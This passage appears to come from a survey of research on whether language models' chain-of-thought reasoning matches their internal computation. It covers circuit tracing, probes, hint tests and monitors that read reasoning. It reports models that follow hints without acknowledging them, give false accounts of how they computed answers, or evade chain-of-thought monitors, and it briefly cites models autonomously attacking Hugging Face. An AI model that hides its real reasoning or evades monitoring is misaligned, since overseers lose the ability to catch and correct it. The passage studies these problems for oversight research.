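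2. The first feed-forward network in effect calculates 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, the number of the next input to read.
3. The second attention head looks for position 3 and copies the input there, a 1.
4. The second feed-forward network combines this input with the state at the current token, also a 1, and outputs the new state, 0.

The model writes the 0, and the next pass repeats the procedure with that 0 and the fourth input. Cabannes and colleagues call this pattern an iteration head. Only the last operation depends on the task, because the others just find the right input.

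They worked out the circuit on paper and then found its attention patterns in trained models. Accuracy stayed perfect when they blocked all other attention routes, but fell almost to chance when they blocked either head's normal target. They also took a model trained to copy its inputs and retrained only the second feed-forward network on parity. The retrained model reached 100% accuracy, which supports the claim that this network performs the update.

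This circuit has all three kinds of match. Each written state takes one pass and can be read directly from the token. In the circuit as described, the first two inputs affect the third state only through the written 1 at position 7. Changing that 1 to a 0 would therefore turn the remaining states from 0 1 into 1 0, as the written procedure implies.

The training data made this outcome likely because it spelled out every state, and each state fitted into one token. Another task in the experiments, s_t = s_{t−1}x_t + 1 (mod 11), closely resembles the one on which CODI's latent tokens kept only the last value or two of a long calculation, but a model trained to write every value can't leave the earlier ones out.

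Even here, a model can write correct text without this circuit. In some models with short hidden states, the second head attended only to every other input, apparently because the first layer had already copied each input to its neighbour. Single-layer models also learned to write correct parity chains, although an iteration head needs two layers. A model can also compute parity without a chain by adding up all the inputs at once, and some narrow models were more accurate when they answered directly.

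### Addition without carrying

A written step can be accurate without showing how the model computed it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any intermediate steps.

The researchers used circuit tracing, which replaces a model's feed-forward networks with a substitute made of features. A feature is a learned direction that becomes active for a recognisable kind of content, such as a number that ends in 9. The influence of feature s on feature t is

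A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is how active feature s is and w_{s→t} is its effect on t per unit of activity. The strongest influences form a graph that leads from the prompt to the next token. For 36+59, the graph contains two parallel paths:

- **Rough size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

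The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got this answer, it described the method taught in schools: 6+9=15, carry the 1, then 3+5+1=9. Both the explanation and the circuit include a step where 6+9 gives a final 5. But the traced circuit has no step that carries a 1, and instead uses the rough estimate to distinguish 95 from 85.

An intervention supports the last-digit path. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active when the model predicted the publication year in a journal citation. Replacing it with the feature for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

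Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own internal method for doing it. Claude gave this explanation after its answer, which weakens the example as evidence against chains of thought, though it is often cited that way. If Claude had written "6+9=15" before answering, later passes could have used the 15. The example does show a limit on how finely text can match computation. A written line "36+59=95" may be a real step in a longer solution, even though the model computes the sum by a method it doesn't describe.

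The researchers also traced some reasoning that came before an answer. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, they found features for the square root of 64, as the written steps implied. In another problem, Claude had to find the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5. Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine, but the graph showed no sign of that calculation. When the prompt suggested that the final answer was 4, Claude worked backwards from 4 to a cosine of 0.8, although its written steps went from the cosine to the answer.

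Circuit tracing can thus identify what led to a particular number in a chain, which few other methods can do. But Anthropic estimates that it captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. So the absence of a calculation from the graph is weaker evidence than the presence of one that passes an intervention test.

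### Answers settled before the writing ends

Larger models can write hundreds of steps, far too many to trace this way. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked a simpler question about them: how early does the model have its final answer? They studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS, with 120 billion, on multiple-choice questions. At many points in each chain, they predicted the model's eventual answer in three ways:

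- A probe read the hidden states of all the tokens so far.
- The researchers cut off the reasoning and made the model choose an answer, a method called forced answering.
- Another language model, the monitor, read the text so far and judged whether it pointed to an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps writing as if it were undecided after it has become confident internally. They measured this by comparing how quickly the probe and the monitor improved over the chain. A value near zero means they improved at about the same rate.

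| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU-Redux questions, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence hardly changed.

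Forced answering is stronger evidence than the probe because the model itself produces the answer. But neither method shows that the remaining text was useless, since a model can use it to check its answer. In a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an option that was correct for Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both its text and the probe switched to another option. Before that step, the answer would have looked settled.

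Stopping DeepSeek-R1's reasoning early, once the probe's confidence reached 95%, kept 97% of the model's original performance on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of performance and saved half the tokens.

These results concern the final answer, so they can't show whether a given step matches a given internal computation. Two details suggest that such a match would be hard to find. First, probes that read one token at a time performed near chance, so the answer was not reliably present in any single hidden state. Second, places where the model wrote that it was reconsidering, backtracking or suddenly realising something were about twice as common per step in the less confident responses, which suggests that they reflect real uncertainty. But they didn't consistently occur near a change in the probe's prediction. In DeepSeek-R1's answers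 to MMLU-Redux questions, reconsiderations tended to follow such changes, while in GPT-OSS they tended to come first, and the pattern depended on the window size.

### Damaging one step at a time

Researchers can test whether a step matters by putting an error in it. Ye, Wong and colleagues did this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). They changed one step, for example from "15×2=30" to "15×2=32", deleted all later steps, and measured how much the model's confidence in the correct answer fell.

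Confidence here is the gap between the score of the correct answer's first token and the highest score of any wrong token, divided by the typical spread of the model's scores. If LD is this standardised gap, the loss is

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

If the gap falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. A negative loss means the damaged chain made the model more confident in the correct answer.

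On GSM8K word problems, the average loss was 97% for Llama, 96% for DeepSeek-Coder and 61% for Gemma, so all three depended heavily on what they had written. On PrOntoQA logic puzzles, all three answered at least 99% correctly, but the average loss was 21% for Llama, 84% for DeepSeek-Coder and −52% for Gemma. Models with nearly equal accuracy can therefore use their written reasoning very differently.

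Ye and colleagues also looked for the step where damage had the greatest effect. They call it the reasoning horizon and conclude that steps beyond it contribute little or even do harm.

| Task | Steps in the chain | Llama | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

They put the horizon at 70–85% of the way through a chain, but the values in the table range from 63% to 100%. Two of the nine values are at the last step, so there are no later steps where a decline could appear. Any set of measurements also has a maximum, and no later value can be higher. In Gemma's PrOntoQA chains, even the maximum was negative, at about −23%, so it marks the step where damage helped least.

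The deletions also make the losses harder to interpret, because damaging step 3 of 8 removes steps 4 to 8, while damaging step 8 removes nothing. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a small loss could mean that the model didn't rely on the damaged step, or that the steps before it were already enough. A large loss near the end could occur because the model merely copies the latest number. If the last step of the running example became "9" instead of "8", such a model would answer 9 whether or not it had used the earlier steps. Gemma's negative scores might partly reflect a preference for shorter chains. Deleting the same steps without adding an error would help separate these explanations.

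Their best-supported result for single steps is therefore that some written content strongly affects the answer. The evidence for a general decline along the chain is much weaker.

On the bracket task, probes recovered the number of open brackets from Gemma's hidden states 82% of the time, but Gemma answered none of the problems correctly. Gemma may not have used the information, but the evidence isn't clear, because a score of zero could also reflect a problem with the format of its answers.

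### Steps that change the likely answer

A step can also be tested without damaging it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped a model before and after each step and let it finish the solution 50 times from each point. If V is the share of these continuations that reach the original final answer, the importance of step t is

A_t = V(after step t) − V(before step t)

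In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the advantage. Du and colleagues count a step as consequential if they can be confident that it changes V by more than 0.1 in either direction.

They applied this to mathematics problems with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In one geometry solution, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake and should check. A reader would have had little reason to treat the two remarks differently, but the first did not change the likely answer. After the second, the model found a sign error in the position of a point, and V rose from about 52% to 94%.

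Such steps were rare, making up only about 2% of the steps in the smallest model's ordinary solutions. Du and colleagues then tested whether other language models could find them from the text. Models that were only given instructions did poorly, so the researchers trained some for the task and examined the 0.5% of steps that these ranked as most important. On held-out problems from the same datasets, 55–60% of those steps were consequential in solutions that ended in a wrong answer, close to the limit set by measurement noise. In correct solutions, only 8–16% were consequential, although the limit was 72%. The gap may partly arise because wrong solutions often go wrong where the model states its final answer, and that place is easy to recognise.

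But a low advantage doesn't mean the model ignores a step. Suppose a capable model almost always solves the running example by writing "6+6÷3". Its chance of reaching 8 is close to 100% before and after that step, so the advantage is near zero. Changing the step to "8+6÷3" could still change the answer to 10. Advantage measures how much a step changes the chance of a correct answer, so it can miss a match in cause, which concerns how the model uses the step's content. Du and colleagues make the same distinction with a logical expression whose parts are necessary but predictable.

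The same distinction affects Du and colleagues' explanation of why some models perform better. With Qwen3's thinking mode, which produces longer reasoning, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But each of their 50 continuations includes new written reasoning, so a model that always writes out a long sum correctly would have a high V at the start even if it couldn't give the answer without writing. Forced answering can distinguish this case from a problem solved in advance, because the model has to answer without reasoning further.

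### Comparing internal features with and without a chain

Other researchers have tried to measure faithfulness directly from hidden states. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five models of up to 9 billion parameters answer questions with and without a chain of thought. They compared each model's hidden state at the answer position in the direct run (r_direct) with the one in the chain-of-thought run (r_chain).

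To make the two states comparable, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands:

a = σ(W_enc r + b_enc)

Here a gives the strength of each feature, and most of its values are zero. A feature is shared if it is active both with and without the chain. The researchers removed all the shared features from the direct run:

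r′ = r_direct − W_dec(a_direct ⊙ m)

The mask m is 1 for shared features and 0 for the rest, and W_dec converts features back into a hidden state. The measure is the resulting fall in the probability of the answer ŷ:

Δp = P(ŷ | r_direct) − P(ŷ | r′)

If removing the shared features lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, Δp is 0.6.

Removing shared features usually had a large effect, while removing equally many active features that weren't shared had almost none. This remained true when the researchers matched the overall size of the change. The amount of overlap, however, was a poor guide to the effect. Among cases with above-average overlap, 54% also had an above-average Δp, where 50% would be expected if the two were unrelated. ("Average" here means the median for each dataset.)

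Wang and colleagues interpret a high Δp as a sign of faithful reasoning, but Δp could also be high when the chain has no effect on the answer. For example, a model might compute 8 directly from "3×2+6÷3" in both runs and ignore the text in between. Its states at the answer position would probably share many features between the runs, and removing those features would reduce its confidence in 8. The study also includes only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain, where it may not need one. Boppana and colleagues would treat an answer that is available from the start as a possible sign of performative reasoning, so the two measures could judge the same chain in opposite ways.

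Because Δp compares only the answer positions, it can't establish anything about the third or fourth written step.

### Comparing circuits with sentences

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, came closer to comparing individual steps. For each sentence in a chain, they selected a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would change what followed. They traced a circuit from these tokens and compressed it into a list of numbers, then represented the written sentence as a second list.

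They then built two graphs, one from the circuits and one from the text, each with one node per sentence. Links connect successive sentences and sentences with similar representations. The unfaithfulness score is the smallest overall difference between the graphs, counting both node contents and links.

The calculation uses the pairing of nodes that makes this difference smallest, and one sentence can be paired partly with several circuits. The score can therefore be low even if written sentence 3 doesn't match internal circuit 3. The list that represents the written sentence is an average of the model's hidden states at layer 15, so both sides of the comparison describe the model's internal activity.

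Shen and colleagues trained the score on chains that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Training lowers the distance for faithful chains and raises it for unfaithful ones. On four datasets, the detector agreed with the labels 69–78% of the time, compared with 53–74% for a language model that judged the text. Accuracy fell by about 15% on average when the researchers removed the network that encodes the circuits, so the circuits seem to contribute useful information.

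But the people who labelled the chains couldn't observe the model's computation. They followed criteria such as whether the reasoning seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance. The detector can help flag chains that people would consider suspicious, but its score isn't an independent measurement of how closely the text matches the computation.

### From short tasks to long reasoning

The methods that explain single steps in the most detail have so far covered the shortest tasks, and the methods that work on very large models reveal less about each step.

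| Evidence | Largest model | What it can establish about one written step |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration head | Two layers | Which input and earlier state produced it |
| Circuit tracing at Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Some of the features that produced one token |
| Probes and forced answers | 671 billion parameters | Whether the final answer is already available |
| Damaged steps | 9 billion | Whether its content affects the answer, mixed with the effect of deleting later steps |
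| Repeated continuations | 8 billion | Whether it changes the likely answer |
| Shared features | 9 billion | Nothing, because the comparison is at the answer position |
| Circuits compared with sentences | 8 billion | Nothing conclusive, because the score is for the whole chain |

How findings from small models change with size depends on the measure. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, Boppana and colleagues could decode the final answer earlier from DeepSeek-R1 than from smaller models trained to imitate it. By their measure, larger models write more reasoning that they don't need. Wang and colleagues found that larger models in the same family generally had a higher Δp, which they interpret as greater faithfulness. Both trends could arise because a larger model can answer more questions without a chain, and its internal features may then be similar whether it writes one or not.

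Whether a model uses its written reasoning therefore depends more on how hard the problem is for that model than on the model's size alone. The results on GPQA-Diamond suggest that even very large models use written reasoning when they can't answer at once, and Du and colleagues found that harder problem sets more often produced at least one consequential step. The behavior of small models on small problems is thus a reasonable guide to whether larger models will use their text on harder ones.

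The parity experiments are a poorer guide to how written steps match internal computation in ordinary language models. In the parity task, each token is a complete state and there is one correct chain. In ordinary reasoning, a step may take dozens of tokens, repeat earlier material or refer to something many paragraphs back. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that a large model might use its early layers to condense each sentence into something like an input or a state, and its later layers to turn the new state back into text. Their experiments don't test this, and Anthropic's researchers say their own method would have to improve before it could handle reasoning thousands of words long.

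## Behavioural tests of whether written reasoning is faithful

Behavioural tests need only prompts and written output, so researchers can run them on almost any model. Probes and circuit tracing also need the model's hidden states, which companies rarely share. Most behavioural tests follow one of two designs from 2023. In a hint test, the experimenter adds a cue that changes the model's answer and checks whether the written reasoning mentions it. In a text-editing test, the experimenter cuts short, corrupts or rewords the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes.

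### Hints that change the answer

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced hint tests in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they put the correct option in the same position in every example question in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) that the models' explanations gave other reasons for the choice and never mentioned the pattern.

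In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and leaked grading code. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

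Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's role. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted it better than size did. Acknowledgement was least common for hints that appealed to an earlier answer (35.5%) and to the professor's opinion (53.9%).

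A model can also switch to the hinted option by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

Reasoning models write a long thinking text and then a shorter answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading one:

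| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In the extreme case of GPT-OSS-120B, none of the 819 answers contained a hint-related word, but 93% of the thinking texts did. Someone who reads only the answers will therefore miss most of what the thinking texts reveal. The exact shares are less certain. Young considers the word search conservative because it misses paraphrases, but it also accepts common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which could appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint. The thinking texts are also much longer than the answers, so they are more likely to contain one of these words by chance.

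Later studies vary how the cue reaches the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…* (2026), Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, the largest being DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. Their cues reveal a user's preferences. For example, a question about a county vote on resettling refugees might follow a summary of the user's political views or a set of emails that suggest them. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's files.

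Gema and colleagues looked for an explicit decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter requirement than a mention. If CFR is the share of answers that follow the preference, and VCR is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, then the rate of unrecorded influence is

UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

This rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages in all 15 models, even though the cue was worded identically. A faithfulness rate measured with hints in the user's message may therefore not apply to a model that works with tools.

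In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), Dhoot, Hao and Roe tested 11 models, including recent closed models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They tested each model on 60 GPQA questions that it could usually answer correctly. They added simple hints that pointed to wrong answers and counted how often the model followed a hint without acknowledging it. From this they subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. The developers of the closed models normally show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, so the original reasoning may have acknowledged a hint that the summary leaves out.

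### Different rates from the same outputs

All these figures depend on how one decides whether a chain has acknowledged a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the 10,276 cases from *Lie to Me*. The first searches for 38 text patterns. The second passes any case without a match to a panel of three language models. The third is Claude Sonnet 4, whose classifications gave the rates above.

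| Model | Text patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B ranks first for faithfulness according to the panel and seventh according to Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranks ninth according to the panel and third according to Sonnet.

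The classifiers disagree most about the professor's opinion. Of 2,034 such cases, both the panel method and Sonnet called 1,095 faithful and 54 unfaithful. The panel method alone called another 883 faithful, and Sonnet alone called 2. They therefore agreed on 56.5% of cases, but two classifiers with these overall rates would agree on 53.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is

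κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

Young attributes the gap to what each method counts. The text patterns detect any mention of the hint, whereas Sonnet is instructed to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. Suppose a chain of thought notes that a professor favours option B, then argues for B from the facts of the case. It clearly mentions the hint, but whether it admits relying on it is open to interpretation. This also explains why the professor's opinion was one of the least acknowledged hints in *Lie to Me* but the most openly mentioned when Young searched with text patterns.

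DeepSeek-R1's rates of 39% in the Anthropic study and 75–95% in Young's therefore don't establish whether the model is mostly faithful. The two studies also used different prompts and versions of the model, so the classifiers may not account for the whole difference. Comparisons within one study are safer. When Gema and colleagues repeated their scoring with a second judge, every model's VCR rose, but the main differences between tool results and user messages remained.

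*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that a chain can leave out a hint without being unfaithful. Treating every omission as unfaithfulness assumes that a step-by-step narrative could capture the model's whole internal computation. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it a serious risk.

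### Editing the reasoning

Experimenters can edit the text of a chain and compare the model's answers, without having to interpret what the chain reveals. Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced four such edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the chain short, added a mistake, reworded the beginning, or replaced the whole chain with dots.

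In one problem, 30% of a population owns a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in the chain of thought to 20%, the model continued from the altered figure and reached 6%. This was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

The next table gives results for four of the eight sets. Each score is roughly the share of answers that changed when the researchers cut the chain or inserted a mistake, averaged over every place where they could do so.

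| Questions | Chain cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 point |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 points |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 points |

The LogiQA results show that an answer can depend on the chain even when the chain hardly improves accuracy, because reasoning can correct wrong answers but also make right ones wrong.

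Reworded chains worked about as well as the originals, which is evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing. Dots in place of the chain gave no benefit over answering directly, so the model was not simply using the extra positions for unwritten computation. But nobody had trained the model to do this, and some of the models that Aswal and colleagues trained with fixed tokens in place of reasoning did come to depend on those positions for arithmetic.

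In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Jia and Mu corrupted one step of a model's chain of thought, deleted the steps after it and made the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B's continuations ended in a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Even without the corruption, the model was right less often on the harder sets, and Jia and Mu conclude that written steps have more influence when a task is hard for the model.

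The GSM8K figure seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that damaging a step greatly reduced Gemma's confidence on the same kind of problem. But they measured confidence immediately after the damaged step, whereas Jia and Mu let the model write more, which gave it a chance to recover.

Recovery from an inserted error doesn't establish that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks, which is how Jia and Mu describe it. If an experimenter changes "6+6÷3" to "7+6÷3", a model that still answers 8 may have noticed the conflict with the problem and recalculated the product. It might have used the original 6 if the text had been left alone. The judge's verdicts can't settle this either, because the share of recoveries it classed as silently bypassing the error varied from 4% to 89% across four versions of its instructions.

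Where a chain states its answer also affects these tests. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-3B complete solutions to 300 GSM8K problems and corrupted the last third of each. Accuracy fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line first. Several models of about 7 billion parameters almost never answered correctly when correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer line, while a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time.

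A drop in accuracy near the end of a chain may therefore reflect copying rather than calculation at that point. Because the solutions came from the dataset, the experiment tests how models read a finished chain, not how they write one. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that in chains models write themselves, the last steps can matter very little once the model has settled on its answer.

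Mehta (2026) tested the extreme case of truncation in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* by asking recent models to answer without writing out any reasoning. For GPT-5.2, this answer differed from the one given after reasoning on 54% of 100 GSM8K problems. The figure was 44% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. Mehta counts every difference as a sign of faithful reasoning, including any caused by a badly formatted or misread answer. When Mehta sampled five solutions per problem instead of one, the figure for Opus 4.5 rose from 27% to 89%. Mehta scored each solution separately, so the average should have stayed about the same, and the jump suggests a fault in the measurement.

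### Tasks that require written reasoning

A model can use most of the hints in these tests without writing anything, so it need not mention them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

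METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One hides the answer in a software log as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. For each clue, METR estimated the probability that a model would assign to the correct solution without reasoning. METR counted the clue as requiring a chain of thought if that probability was 1% or less. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its reasoning nor mentioned the clue.

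The result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which a chain must show every major step of the calculation but can give a false account of where the calculation came from. For example, if the clue were "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" and the model claimed to have dreamt that it should multiply 8 by 2, then added 7, METR would count the chain as faithful. Under a strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

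The chains were still informative enough for OpenAI's o3, reading them without seeing the clues, to detect 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identify 96.2% of the runs that did not. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues, so METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on them, which may also have made the models more likely to disclose that they used them. METR also tried prompts that encouraged concealment, and the results held up when the encouragement was modest.

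Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made a similar argument from tests of Google's Gemini models in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Dhoot and colleagues repeated their experiment on the 11 models described earlier. When a model had to work out the hinted answer from a complicated rule, the rate of following the hint without acknowledging it fell close to the no-hint rate for most of them. GPT-5.5's excess over that rate dropped from 38 points to 5. The experiment can't show whether models fail to follow such hints because they can't decode them silently or because they are less willing to use a hint once they have to reason openly.

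Dhoot and colleagues define the necessity of a chain of thought as a model's accuracy at decoding a hint with written reasoning minus its accuracy without it. For multiplying large numbers, necessity was at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8 but 0.44–0.56 for GPT-5.5. One model may therefore need to write out reasoning that another can do internally, and which tasks require writing will change as models improve. Necessity did not fully explain why models were open about using hints, since they followed a hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time across all combinations of model and type of complex hint, including those where writing was unnecessary.

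### From dependence on the text to individual steps

According to Barez and colleagues, a chain of thought is faithful only if it states the important causes of the answer and the answer depends on it. Hint tests check the first condition, and editing the chain's text checks the second. Barez and colleagues add that a chain can be informative without mapping one-to-one to internal computation, so a model could do well on both tests without such a mapping.

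In the running example, suppose the prompt contains a false remark that the answer is 9, and the model writes "6+6÷3, 6+2, 9" without mentioning the remark. The chain is incomplete, but its first two rounds may still describe what the model computed. A chain that did mention the remark could still misdescribe the arithmetic.

If an experimenter changes "6+2" to "8+2" in the text and the model answers 10, the answer depends on the written 8. As with swaps of hidden states, this result doesn't show whether the model followed the written order, because a model that had already divided 6 by 3 while writing the first round would give the same answer. METR's necessity argument doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it shows that a model needs to write something down, not which operations it performs in each pass.

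Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared text edits with activation patching in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) to see what the edits miss. They gave Qwen3-4B chains of two to six linked facts about invented names, and the model wrote down the name it reached at each step. The text edit replaced one of these names with another. The patch left the text alone and replaced the hidden states at that name with states from a run in which the step had a different name. Either change should lead to a specific new answer.

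The text edit produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time and the patch 76.9%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its stated steps. But the gap may be partly because the patch is a weaker intervention. A text edit changes the name at every layer, while the patch changes it only from one layer onwards, so the original name can still reach later tokens from the layers below. Even patching the relevant fact in the prompt succeeded only 83% of the time.

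The patch comes close to showing a match in cause for the result of a written step, because the patched content carries through to the predicted answer. But both interventions start after the model has found the name and written it down. They test how the model uses a step, but they don't show whether it found the name in one pass or several, or whether it found it at that step or earlier.

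## The argument that aligned steps make reasoning more transparent

The main reason to want internal steps that match written ones is oversight. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reasoning in hidden states conceals steps that written reasoning would show.
2. Step supervision makes the hidden steps readable.
3. Someone who can read the steps can find errors, correct a faulty step and watch for dangerous behaviour.
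4. A model whose internal steps match written ones is therefore easier to oversee.

The parts of this argument come from different works. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that written reasoning helps people catch misbehaviour, and that models which reason in hidden states could remove this benefit. The second premise comes from Yu and colleagues, who call their step-supervised looped model interpretable. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) connects the two ideas by suggesting that developers might have to train another model to translate a system's reasoning into text that a monitor can read.

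### Why written reasoning is worth reading

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely. Korbak and colleagues point out that misbehaving models often state their plans outright, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Chains of thought can also help people investigate an incident afterwards. After several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, that the models' chains of thought were one of the few ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

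Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might reveal its plans in writing. It may tend to think out loud, which is useful but unreliable, or the task may be too hard to do without writing. The second reason comes from how an ordinary transformer works. Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, even when attention carries it to a later position. Suppose a 12-layer model finishes computing 3×2 at layer 10, but the circuit that could use the result is in layers 3 to 5. The 6 can reach those layers only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text at some point.

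This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues expect that they usually can, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do.

Looped transformers and models with latent tokens don't need to write out intermediate steps, because they send the top layer's output back to the bottom layer as a list of numbers. Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not have to put any of their reasoning into words.

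Dilgren and Wiegreffe ask whether current latent-reasoning models justify this concern and conclude that the models largely encode interpretable processes. Their evidence is reassuring about small models that do arithmetic. But those models gained little or nothing from their latent tokens compared with answering directly, and the concern is about models that can do much more by reasoning in hidden states than by answering directly.

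Whether aligned steps make reasoning more transparent also depends on the baseline. Step supervision clearly makes a latent-reasoning model more legible than the same model trained only on answers. But a model that writes its reasoning is already legible, and everything it computes afterwards takes that text as input, which is not true of the decoded steps in RELAY and LOTUS. Replacing written reasoning with supervised hidden steps could therefore make oversight harder, even if every step decoded perfectly.

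### A readout the model does not rely on

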